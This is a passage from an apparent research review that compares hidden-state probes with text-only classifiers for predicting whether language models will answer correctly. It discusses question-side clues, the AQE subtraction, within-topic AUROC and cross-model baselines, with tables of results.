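| Model's success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

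The probe and TF-IDF both rank problems by human difficulty better than by the model's success. TF-IDF reaches 83% to 89% of the probe's correlation for human difficulty, but only 62% to 73% for the model's success rate. This makes sense if a problem's wording shows fairly well how hard people will find it, while a model's success depends partly on the model. Noise from estimating success with only five attempts is unlikely to explain the lower share, because it should reduce both predictors' correlations with success by about the same proportion.

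At every reasoning level, the probe was better than the human difficulty ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get right by majority vote over five answers. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as reasoning increased. The probe is therefore doing more than reproducing human judgments of difficulty.

This does not show that the extra information is hidden from a reader of the text, because the probe learned from the model's past successes and failures, while the human ratings contain nothing about the model. TF-IDF is the fairer comparison because it learned from the same record as the probe. On this majority-vote task, its margin above chance was about two thirds of the probe's at each reasoning level.

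More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B's results harder to predict on these contest problems. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at low reasoning to 0.691 at high, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.692 to 0.625, so the probe's lead narrowed from 0.10 to 0.07. But on MATH, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Its average over the three math test sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but most of that drop comes from AIME, where the model failed only two of 30 problems at high reasoning.

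### Medical exams and reasoning puzzles

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, wanted a small model running on local hardware to decide when to answer directly, when to reason first and when to pass a question to a person. They tested Qwen 3.5 4B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on multiple-choice reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They compared the probe with ModernBERT, a classifier trained only on the question text. Averaged over direct answers and answers with reasoning, ModernBERT scored 0.53 on MedQA against the probe's 0.63, and 0.74 on BBH against 0.81. Its margin over the chance score of 0.5 was 23% of the probe's margin on MedQA and 77% on BBH.

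Before fitting the probe in this comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen itself so that its hidden states would predict correctness. A four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict errors from a question works much like a fine-tuned text classifier, so some of the probe's advantage over ModernBERT may come from size. Another model of the same size might have done as well.

Alkiek and colleagues also report probes on the original model, which better test what its hidden states make available. These probes lead text-only classifiers by much smaller margins. When the model answered directly, the probe scored 0.594 on MedQA against 0.540 for the text-only classifier, and 0.611 on MedMCQA against 0.573. On BBH the scores were 0.735 and 0.714, so the text-only classifier recovered 91% of the probe's margin above 0.5. When the model reasoned before answering BBH questions, the scores rose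 to 0.828 and 0.805, and the text-only classifier recovered 93%. These are single runs, and the BBH test set has 906 questions, so leads of about 0.02 may be noise.

The researchers suggest that the text of a BBH question shows how difficult it is, while success on a medical question depends on whether the model has learned the relevant fact. The claim about BBH is plausible because their set mixes 16 kinds of puzzle, including some that require tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects. A classifier could do well by identifying the kind of puzzle and learning how often the model solves it.

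The medical results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because the original model's probe predicts little there either. Too little training data probably doesn't explain this, since MedQA had 10,178 training questions and BBH had only 2,188. The model sampled its answers, so whether it was correct was partly random. A probe at the end of the model's direct answer to a MedQA question reached 0.716. Much of the predictable variation could therefore be detected only after the model had answered.

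### Trivia and new kinds of question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the strongest text representation of the four studies. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, then trained logistic regression and XGBoost classifiers on those numbers. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The text-only classifiers usually beat the probe on new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training. Logistic regression beat it by about 0.05 for each of five of the six models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, for which the probe scored 0.826 and logistic regression 0.759. XGBoost beat the probe for all six models, scoring 0.853 for Llama 3.3 70B.

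The probe was also at a disadvantage because it was simply the difference between two average hidden states, whereas the text classifiers had weights fitted to the data. The researchers chose this method to test whether a single direction separates right from wrong answers, and they acknowledge that more flexible probes might predict better. Logistic regression on the hidden states might have closed the gap. The TriviaQA result therefore shows that question text can be highly informative, but not that hidden states are less informative.

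The ranking changed when the researchers applied the same predictors, without retraining, to questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic medals and arithmetic. The probe beat logistic regression on text for every model on the people dataset, by 0.06 to 0.13, and on the cities dataset, by 0.07 to 0.22. On arithmetic its lead ranged from 0.29 to 0.51. The probe also usually beat the models' stated confidence.

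On medals, the probe scored higher than the text-only classifier for five of the six models, though its lead for Mistral 7B was only 0.007. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.586 and the text-only classifier 0.622. On GSM8K, the text-only classifier scored higher for four of the six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B and Ministral 8B. No GSM8K score exceeded about 0.60, so neither method predicted correct answers well.

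The researchers infer that the text classifier probably relied on spurious correlations that did not hold on new datasets, while the hidden states contained a real signal of the model's competence. One comparison supports the first part of this inference. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost on the same embeddings raised the TriviaQA scores by 0.04 to 0.09 but lowered the notable-people scores by 0.07 to 0.12, so some of what the text classifiers learned was specific to TriviaQA.

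However, a clue can be specific to a dataset without being spurious. Suppose a model answers geography questions well and pop music questions badly. A classifier could learn this real pattern from TriviaQA, but the pattern cannot help it rank questions in the cities dataset, which all have the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and differ only in the city. To rank those, the classifier would need to estimate how familiar each city is.

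Poor transfer also does not show that the embeddings lack the necessary information. Testing that would require training a text classifier on some of the city questions and evaluating it on the rest. The researchers trained probes on each dataset in this way, but they trained the text classifiers only on TriviaQA. On arithmetic, the text classifier scored below 0.5 for five of the six models, but trivia questions offer little chance to learn that "What is 5 plus 2?" is easier than a sum with long numbers. A text classifier trained on arithmetic could probably use the size of the numbers, so the probe's huge lead there mostly reflects the text classifier's lack of arithmetic training.

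Another possible explanation is the probe's simplicity. A difference between two averages cannot fit complicated patterns in the training set, which may help it transfer whatever its input. Testing a difference of averages on the text embeddings and logistic regression on the hidden states would separate the effect of the method from that of the input.

Probes can also learn cues specific to a dataset. The directions found on the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another and often transferred poorly, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute to such cues. The TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B did rank city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but with a cutoff chosen on TriviaQA, its accuracy on them was only 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a probe trained on city questions.

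For someone with only general trivia to train on, this probe was still a better choice than these text classifiers for several new kinds of factual question. It remains unclear whether the probe did better because hidden states contain information about which questions the model can answer correctly.

### Why the margins differ

The table gives the share recovered by text for some of these comparisons. The scores from Afzal and colleagues are accuracies, for which chance is 50%, and the rest are AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5. The rows for Alkiek and colleagues use the original model answering directly.

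| Study | Target model | Test questions | Text-only classifier | Text score | Probe score | Share recovered by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | BERT embedding | 53.5% | 60.0% | 35% |
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | BERT embedding | 69.1% | 76.4% | 72% |
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Cn-K12 | BERT embedding | 66.2% | 69.1% | 85% |
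| Afzal and colleagues | Mistral-7B | AQuA | BERT embedding | 60.1% | 64.7% | 69% |
| Afzal and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Olympiad | BERT embedding | 68.8% | 71.8% | 86% |
| Afzal and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Cn-K12 | BERT embedding | 65.5% | 67.1% | 91% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | MATH | TF-IDF | 0.762 | 0.837 | 78% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | GSM8K | Word count | 0.66 | 0.762 | 61% |
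| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | TF-IDF | 0.86 | 0.91 | 88% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | TF-IDF | 0.83 | 0.81 | 106% |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B | MedQA | ModernBERT | 0.540 | 0.594 | 43% |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B | MedMCQA | ModernBERT | 0.573 | 0.611 | 66% |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B | BBH | ModernBERT | 0.714 | 0.735 | 91% |
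| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | Embedding, logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.826 | 79% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | Embedding, XGBoost | 0.853 | 0.826 | 108% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | Embedding, logistic regression | 0.846 | 0.796 | 117% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Cities, after training on TriviaQA | Embedding, logistic regression | 0.710 | 0.880 | 55% |

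The probe's advantage over text-only classifiers depends heavily on the task. Text-only classifiers achieve most of the probe's score on MATH, BBH and LiveCodeBench, probably because these sets mix easy and hard kinds of problem whose text looks different. They achieve less of it on GSM8K and MedQA, whose questions look more alike. The margin can be small even on factual questions, where Kazei found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points.

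The strength of the text classifier matters at least as much. For one model on LiveCodeBench, the share rises from 34% to 88% when the classifier uses word frequencies instead of length. For Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, the text classifier loses to the probe when it uses logistic regression but beats it when it uses XGBoost. None of the four studies fine-tuned a text-only classifier as large as its target model, so they may still overstate the probe's advantage.

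A study of diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps, suggests how well a stronger text-only classifier could do. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) probed two of these models at the first step and predicted success on four tasks with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80. A probe on the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, did about as well on most tasks. Chiu and Liu concluded that much of the early signal reflects prompt difficulty that any model could detect. Comparing only prompts of similar length lowered the scores by just 0.02 on average, so prompt length was not the main clue.

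The effect of the target model is harder to isolate. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose probe beat logistic regression on TriviaQA, and its probe also had the largest lead on medals, at 0.20. Larger models may represent their own knowledge more clearly, but this evidence comes from a single model. In the results from Afzal and colleagues, the text-only classifier recovers more for Mistral than for Llama on all three problem sources. However, the two models were tested on different problems, and only Llama's test labels came from people.

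Probes beat text-only classifiers by the widest margins when the test data differed from the training data. But in the test with logical premises, four simple difficulty features transferred better than any probe. A feature such as the number of premises means the same thing in new data, whereas what a classifier learns from trivia topics is of little use when every question is about a city.

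## How datasets let the question give away whether the model will be right

Text-only classifiers can do well because a model's success rate often varies between kinds of question, and the kind is apparent from the text. Suppose a test has 100 history questions and 100 music questions, and the model answers 80 of the history questions and 20 of the music questions correctly. A classifier that receives only the topic predicts "correct" for every history question and "wrong" for every music question. Its predictions are right for 80 questions on each topic, so its accuracy is 80%.

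The classifier's AUROC is also 0.80. The model gave 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, which makes 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 6,400 pairs, the correct answer is about history and the wrong one about music, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In 400 pairs, the topics are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 3,200 pairs, both answers are on the same topic and get the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80.

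Yet the classifier cannot tell which history questions the model will miss. Within either topic every question gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the overall score into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32, the AUROC within topics is 0.5 and the AUROC between topics is 6,400/6,800, or 0.94.

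Suppose a probe also places every history question above every music question, but ranks the questions within each topic with an AUROC of 0.70. Its overall AUROC is 0.86. The probe's ability to judge individual questions adds only about 0.06 to the topic classifier's score.

### Answer keys, topics and question types

Seo and colleagues looked for such clues in datasets of short factual questions that researchers use to test probes. One source is an incomplete answer key. In ParaRel, a collection of facts in fill-in form, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is therefore marked wrong when it is right. If many field-of-work questions have this flaw, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for all of them. This raises the probe's score, but the gain would disappear if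 the key were corrected.

An audit of the original ParaRel supports the complaint. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) found separate entries naming Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so a model that always answers "Sony" gets one right and one wrong. Such duplicates made up 280 of the 900 entries about official languages, but no more than 10% of the entries in any relation that the audit kept. The kind of fact therefore predicts how often a good answer will be marked wrong. Counting duplicates also misses cases like Bernoulli's, where the dataset lists only one of several right answers.

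A question's topic helps predict whether the model will be right even when the answer key has no errors, as in the history and music example. Each topic in ParaRel is a single relation, such as field of work or official language, and on many of these Llama-3-8B gets nearly all or nearly none of the questions right.

A question's type helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, because some types are easy to guess. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions with several answer formats, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 55% of those asking for a named entity and 40% of those asking for a number. A predictor that recognizes the format can use these rates without detecting whether the model has learned the answer.

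Seo and colleagues also list matters of taste, answers that change with time (such as a living person's age) and the question's overall complexity. Dates are a similar clue in Kazei's questions. Nobody can be sure of having found every such clue, so Seo and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the total effect without listing them.

### Subtracting what the question shows

They call their estimate the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. To compute it, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each question and marked the answer right or wrong. They trained a probe, here a small three-layer neural network, to predict the mark from a hidden state at the start of the answer. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict Llama's marks from embeddings of the same questions produced by sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters.

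The second network's score, the AQE, is the score of a text-only classifier. Seo and colleagues subtract it from the probe's score and interpret the remainder as the contribution of Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. They reason that sBERT can recognize a question's topic or type but is too small to hold much factual knowledge, so whatever it predicts must come from the question.

The AQE, measured as AUROC, was 0.83 on ParaRel, 0.67 on Mintaka, 0.70 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on both HaluEval and SimpleQuestions. It was 0.69 on Explain, a dataset Seo and colleagues built that asks the model for free-form explanations. Accuracy makes some of these results look better than they are. The text classifier was 82.4% accurate on SimpleQuestions, but always predicting "wrong" would have been 80.2% accurate. On Explain, the classifier was 65.7% accurate, below the 68.4% from always predicting "wrong".

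The effect is largest on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so chance is 50. The probe scored 88.76 and the AQE was 82.61, a difference of 6.15. When they trained both predictors on 15 relations and tested them on 16 others, the probe fell to 70.34 and the AQE to 57.55, a difference of 12.79.

Some remainders in the paper don't match the scores they should come from, so the table recomputes the remainders for the 8B model. It also adds the share recovered by text.

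| Dataset | Version | Probe | AQE | Printed remainder | Recomputed remainder | Share recovered by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 84% |
| ParaRel | New topics in the test | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 | 12.79 | 37% |
| Mintaka | Original | 77.09 | 66.67 | 8.54 | 10.42 | 62% |
| Mintaka | No yes-or-no or number questions | 75.70 | 64.06 | 11.64 | 11.64 | 55% |
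| Mintaka | The same, with new topics in the test | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 | 11.17 | 51% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 80.58 | 70.14 | 12.21 | 10.44 | 66% |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 | 17.80 | 23% |
| Explain | Original | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 | 15.28 | 56% |
| Explain | New topics in the test | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 64% |

Both errors in the table seem to come from HaluEval's results. Subtracting 68.55, HaluEval's AQE in accuracy, gives the printed remainder for Mintaka, and subtracting 68.37, HaluEval's AQE in AUROC, gives the one for HotpotQA. Two remainders for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are also one point too low. The remainder for the original ParaRel should be 3.90 instead of 2.90, and the remainder for Mintaka without yes-or-no and number questions should be 11.19 instead of 10.19.

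These corrections weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Seo and colleagues report that the remainder grows when they remove question-side clues, and infer that the probe then relies more on information about the model. The corrected remainder shows a large increase only on ParaRel and HotpotQA. It hardly changes on Mintaka, going from 10.42 to 11.64 and then 11.17. It falls by more than half on Explain, which they acknowledge as a limit of hidden-state methods for long answers.

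The HotpotQA increase is doubtful. Seo and colleagues report that the text classifier was 76.0% accurate after the comparison questions were removed. Always predicting "wrong" would have been 70.9% accurate. Together, these figures imply an AUROC of at least 0.59, unless the classifier ranks questions worse than chance on one side of its cutoff, but the reported AUROC is 0.55. The probe was only 0.28 percentage points more accurate than the text classifier. The success rates by question type are also inconsistent, since 68% and 85% cannot average to the 33% reported for HotpotQA as a whole.

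### Why the remainder is hard to interpret

The subtraction assumes that a probe's AUROC is the sum of a question part and a model part. AUROC does not add up this way. Suppose the question-side and model-specific clues are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed, and each is normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong answers. Write $A_Q$ for the AUROC from the question-side clues alone, $A_M$ for the AUROC from the model-specific clues alone and $A$ for the AUROC from the best combination. Then

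$$z(A)^2 = z(A_Q)^2 + z(A_M)^2$$

where $z(A)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $A$ of the area to its left. Let the model-specific clues alone score 0.70. If the question-side clues score 0.80, the combination scores 0.84 and the remainder is 0.04. If the question-side clues score 0.60, the combination scores 0.72 and the remainder is 0.12. The remainder triples although the model-specific clues are equally good in both cases.

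For ParaRel, the formula implies that the model-specific clues alone would score 0.78 on the original test and 0.69 on the new topics, even though the remainder doubles from the first to the second. The formula's assumptions are too simple for these to be good estimates, but the calculation shows that the larger remainder is not evidence that the probe used more information about the model.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they add a new test to an existing forecast of disease. Enserro and Miller (2025) explain in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* that a useful new measurement may barely raise the AUROC if the existing forecast is already good. Kirin found that question features predicted much of what a probe predicted, and was right to decline to estimate what share of the information in the hidden states was about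 difficulty.

sBERT is a small encoder, so it may miss a question-side clue that is easy to read from Llama's hidden states. The subtraction then counts that clue as Llama's self-awareness. Seo and colleagues argue that sBERT captures simple properties such as topic as well as a large model does, but a question's difficulty can depend on subtler properties, such as how obscure a name is. The choice of classifier also matters, because on the original ParaRel, a gain like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got from XGBoost could remove most or all of the 6.15-point remainder.

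The encoder may also know some of the facts, which would make the remainder too small. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ParaRel, tested whether several small models could pick the right answer from each relation's possible answers. BERT-base was right 45.8% of the time, and ALBERT-base, which has about 12 million parameters, was right 29.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 23.1% of the time. So even very small models can store some of these facts, although training sBERT to compare sentences may have erased some of what it had learned.

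If a small encoder has learned a fact, that fact is probably widespread in public text, so Llama is likely to know it too. Whether the AQE should include this information depends on what one wants to exclude. A well-informed person could also guess that most language models know the capital of France, so a fact's fame is arguably a question-side clue. But Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT's knowledge is independent of Llama's, which is unlikely when both learned from similar text. Replacing the encoder with another large model's hidden states can test how much the encoder matters.

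### Splitting by topic and scoring within topics

Some remedies change the dataset. Mintaka's questions often include extra conditions so that only one answer fits. For example, a question might ask for a film's director and also name the school the director attended. Researchers can drop questions that are easy to guess, as Seo and colleagues did with HotpotQA's comparisons. They can also keep the test topics out of the training set so that a predictor can't memorize each test topic's success rate.

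A topic split does not isolate model-specific information, however. On ParaRel, the original test and the new one contain different questions, so part of the change in scores may come from the questions themselves. The new test also pools 16 relations, and a predictor still gains if it can guess which whole relations will be hard. Finally, the text classifier gets no chance to learn what distinguishes easy from hard questions in the new topics, the same handicap that the trivia-trained text classifiers had on cities and arithmetic. (On ParaRel's new topics, a confidence score from Llama's first answer token did better than the probe.)

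Scoring within topics addresses the problem more directly. The researcher trains both predictors on every topic, computes each one's AUROC on each test topic, and averages the results. The topic-only classifier from the opening example would score 0.5. A text classifier that also uses each question's wording might score higher, so the probe still needs a text baseline within each topic.

Another option is to balance the outcomes within each topic. In the opening example, one could keep 20 correct and 20 wrong answers from each, so that the topic no longer predicts success. But the pooled AUROC can then understate how well a probe ranks answers within a topic. The probe that ranks every history question above every music question and scores 0.70 within each topic would get a pooled AUROC of 0.60, because half the pairs now compare different topics, and on those it does no better than chance.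 Averaging the within-topic scores would still give 0.70.

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) describe both distortions for medical tests in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*. Suppose a test's readings run higher at one clinic than at another, even among healthy people. Combining the two clinics' data makes the test look better than it is at either clinic if disease is also more common where readings run higher, and worse if disease is equally common at both. To adjust for this, they score the test within each clinic and take a weighted average of those scores.

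In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, Janes and Pepe (2006) warn against confusing this adjusted score with the improvement from adding a test to what is already known about the patient. Either can be large while the other is small. For probes, the adjusted score shows how well the hidden states rank questions on the same topic, not how much adding them would improve a predictor that already uses the topic.

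Bulut took within-group scoring to an extreme by making each group a single math problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons step by step, attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe on the hidden states four tokens into the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Within problems, its AUROC was 0.496, where chance is 0.5, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The probe therefore picked up differences in how often the model solves each problem, with no detectable ability to predict whether a particular attempt would succeed.

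The probe could have used more than question-side information and still produced that result. Everything about the problem is constant within a group, including whether this model is good at it, so the test removes model-specific information along with topic and difficulty. A probe on the prompt-final hidden state would score exactly 0.5, because the same prompt always produces the same state.

Within-question scores are more useful for predictors that examine what the model writes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe for judging sampled answers to TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.948 overall and 0.743 when ranking answers to the same question. A text baseline is still necessary. On Kirin's logic questions, a probe on early tokens picked the correct one of two answers to the same question 71% of the time, while TF-IDF on the same tokens did so 76% of the time.

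A test for model-specific information in a prompt-final state should use groups of similar questions with different outcomes, such as the questions about which country a city is in. Kazei used three broader question categories, with success rates of 62%, 33% and 20%, but found that the probe's margins for correctness within single categories were consistent with zero.

The method has practical limits. Researchers have to define the groups, and a broad one such as "history" still contains easier and harder kinds of question. Groups with success rates near 0 or 1, including many ParaRel relations, contain few correct–wrong pairs. The score also depends somewhat on how the groups are averaged. Bulut's within-problem score was 0.496 when weighted by each problem's number of failures and 0.515 when weighted by its number of pairs, although both are consistent with chance.

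### Questions with misleading wording

A harder test uses questions whose surface clues point to the wrong prediction. *Structured but Silent* includes 220 such requests, but its probes predict what a request needs rather than how the model will behave. They predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change to an external system, such as making a booking.

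One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires a search of live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labeled them without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept only the requests that passed their checks and finalized the set before testing any classifier on it.

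On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for the text-only classifiers. On the misleading requests, the probes got 58% to 62% and the text-only classifiers 36% to 39%. The probes' lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 7 to 9 percentage points to between 20 and 24, although the misleading wording also lowered the probes' accuracy by at least 30 points.

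This experiment also shows why a small encoder is a risky baseline for question-side information. The labels depend only on the request and would be the same for any model, so any lead the probes have over the text-only classifiers must come from question-side information that those classifiers failed to extract. One of the classifiers used E5-large, a much larger encoder than sBERT, and the probes still beat it by 21 to 25 points on the misleading requests. By the logic of AQE, those points would measure the models' awareness of their own knowledge, but the task involves no such awareness.

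A similar test for predicting correctness would use questions where the obvious clues suggest the wrong outcome, such as well-known facts in a topic where the model usually fails and obscure facts in a topic where it usually succeeds. The researcher should choose these questions by their clues, using success rates measured on other data. Choosing questions because the text-only classifier got them wrong would guarantee it a low score and give the probe an unfair advantage.

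## Other models' hidden states as a baseline

Another large model's hidden states are a stricter baseline than a small text-only classifier. For example, to predict which questions model A will answer correctly, a researcher trains one probe on A's hidden states and another on a second model B's hidden states for the same questions. Both probes learn from A's record of right and wrong answers.

B's states can represent a question's topic, format and difficulty about as well as A's can, so they avoid the main weakness of the small encoder behind the AQE. But they can't directly represent whether A has stored a particular fact. If B's states predict A's results as well as A's own states do, the probe's success isn't evidence that it uses information specific to A.

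An advantage for A's own states isn't conclusive either, because A may just represent questions better than B does. Running the test in both directions helps separate the two explanations. Suppose A's states predict A's results with an AUROC 0.04 higher than B's states do. If A's states also predict B's results with an AUROC 0.04 higher than B's own states do, then A represents questions better. The advantage of own states is +0.04 for A and −0.04 for B, which averages to zero.

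### Training models on each other's results

Anthropic researchers ran an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter models, which had the same design but different training data, to estimate their own chances of answering a trivia question correctly. On 650 test questions, only model A was right, and on 826 others, only model B was right. A's estimates averaged 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. B's estimates averaged 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right.

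These differences of five to seven points could come from the training record alone. For example, a classifier trained on B's results may learn that B is good at questions about television, whichever model's states it uses. The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's results. Both models predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. On B's results, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846.

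*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the same exchange with newer models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and a judge model with the answer key marked the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked responses, either its own or the other model's, and tested it on about 3,500 more.

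When the predictor was given the answer as well as the question, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. But Qwen is the stronger model and could check Llama's answers. An outside model can also be better at locating errors in text that has already been written. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the hidden states of a model with 1.7 billion parameters located the start of Mistral's hallucinations slightly better than Mistral's own states.

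Only the condition without answers bears on forecasting. In it, the predictor received just the question and the name of the model that would answer it. Xiao and colleagues found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

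But these accuracies are weak evidence. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as any of the four predictors. The table gives AUROC, which is more informative here, for three pairs from Xiao and colleagues and for the two 12-billion-parameter models from the Anthropic experiment.

| Pair of models | Results to predict | AUROC, same model | AUROC, other model | Difference |
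|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (12B) | A | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| A and B (12B) | B | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 | +0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 | −0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 | −0.032 |
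| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.042 |

In each of the three newer pairs, one model was better at predicting both models' results. Qwen2.5-72B's lead of 0.031 on its own results looks mostly like a general advantage, though its lead on Llama's results was only 0.006. Averaging the two differences within each pair leaves a self-prediction advantage of 0.005 to 0.013. That may be noise, because Xiao and colleagues got scores of 0.730 and 0.719 from two separate sets of runs in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict itself.

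These predictors were fine-tuned models, not probes on fixed hidden states. Fine-tuning can change what the states represent, so it might hide a private signal or make one easier to use. Xiao and colleagues checked for this by asking five models, without further training, whether each of the five had answered correctly. Self-prediction had no consistent advantage in that test either, although the predictors could probably see the answers.

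### Probes on three models and five datasets

Ashuach and colleagues ran the exchange with probes on three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without supporting documents, and math problems from MATH and GSM1K. GSM1K had about 1,000 grade-school problems, and the other datasets had 4,000 to 10,000 questions each.

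The researchers saved the hidden state of each question's last token at every fifth layer and trained a logistic regression probe on each saved layer. For each target model, they compared probes on its own states with probes on the other two models' states. They also tried the states of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text embedding model of similar size. Their main score was the AUROC averaged over layers.

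On the full test sets, a model's own states had little or no advantage. In math, the embedding model's and other language models' states worked equally well. On factual questions, a model's own states were slightly better than the embedding model's, but for Llama and Qwen they were no better than another language model's. Gemma's own states predicted Gemma better than the other models' states did, by about 0.02. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

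Much of the information the probes used was tied to particular words. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for that sentence. The new probes kept 54% of the original gain over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they scored 0.49, or chance level. So on factual questions, a probe can do fairly well using only the people, places and things a question mentions. This experiment can't show whether the probe responds to how well known they are in general or to how much the target model has learned about them.

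### How agreement between models can hide a private signal

Equal scores on the full test sets don't prove that the models lack privileged knowledge, Ashuach and colleagues' term for a model's private information about its own correctness. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. So if model B's hidden states show whether B knows an answer, they will usually also indicate whether model A knows it.

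Other comparisons also suggest that models' strengths and weaknesses overlap heavily. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in measured capability was specific to individual models. In Xiao and colleagues' condition without answers, a predictor trained on eight models' records was two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained only on the target's record.

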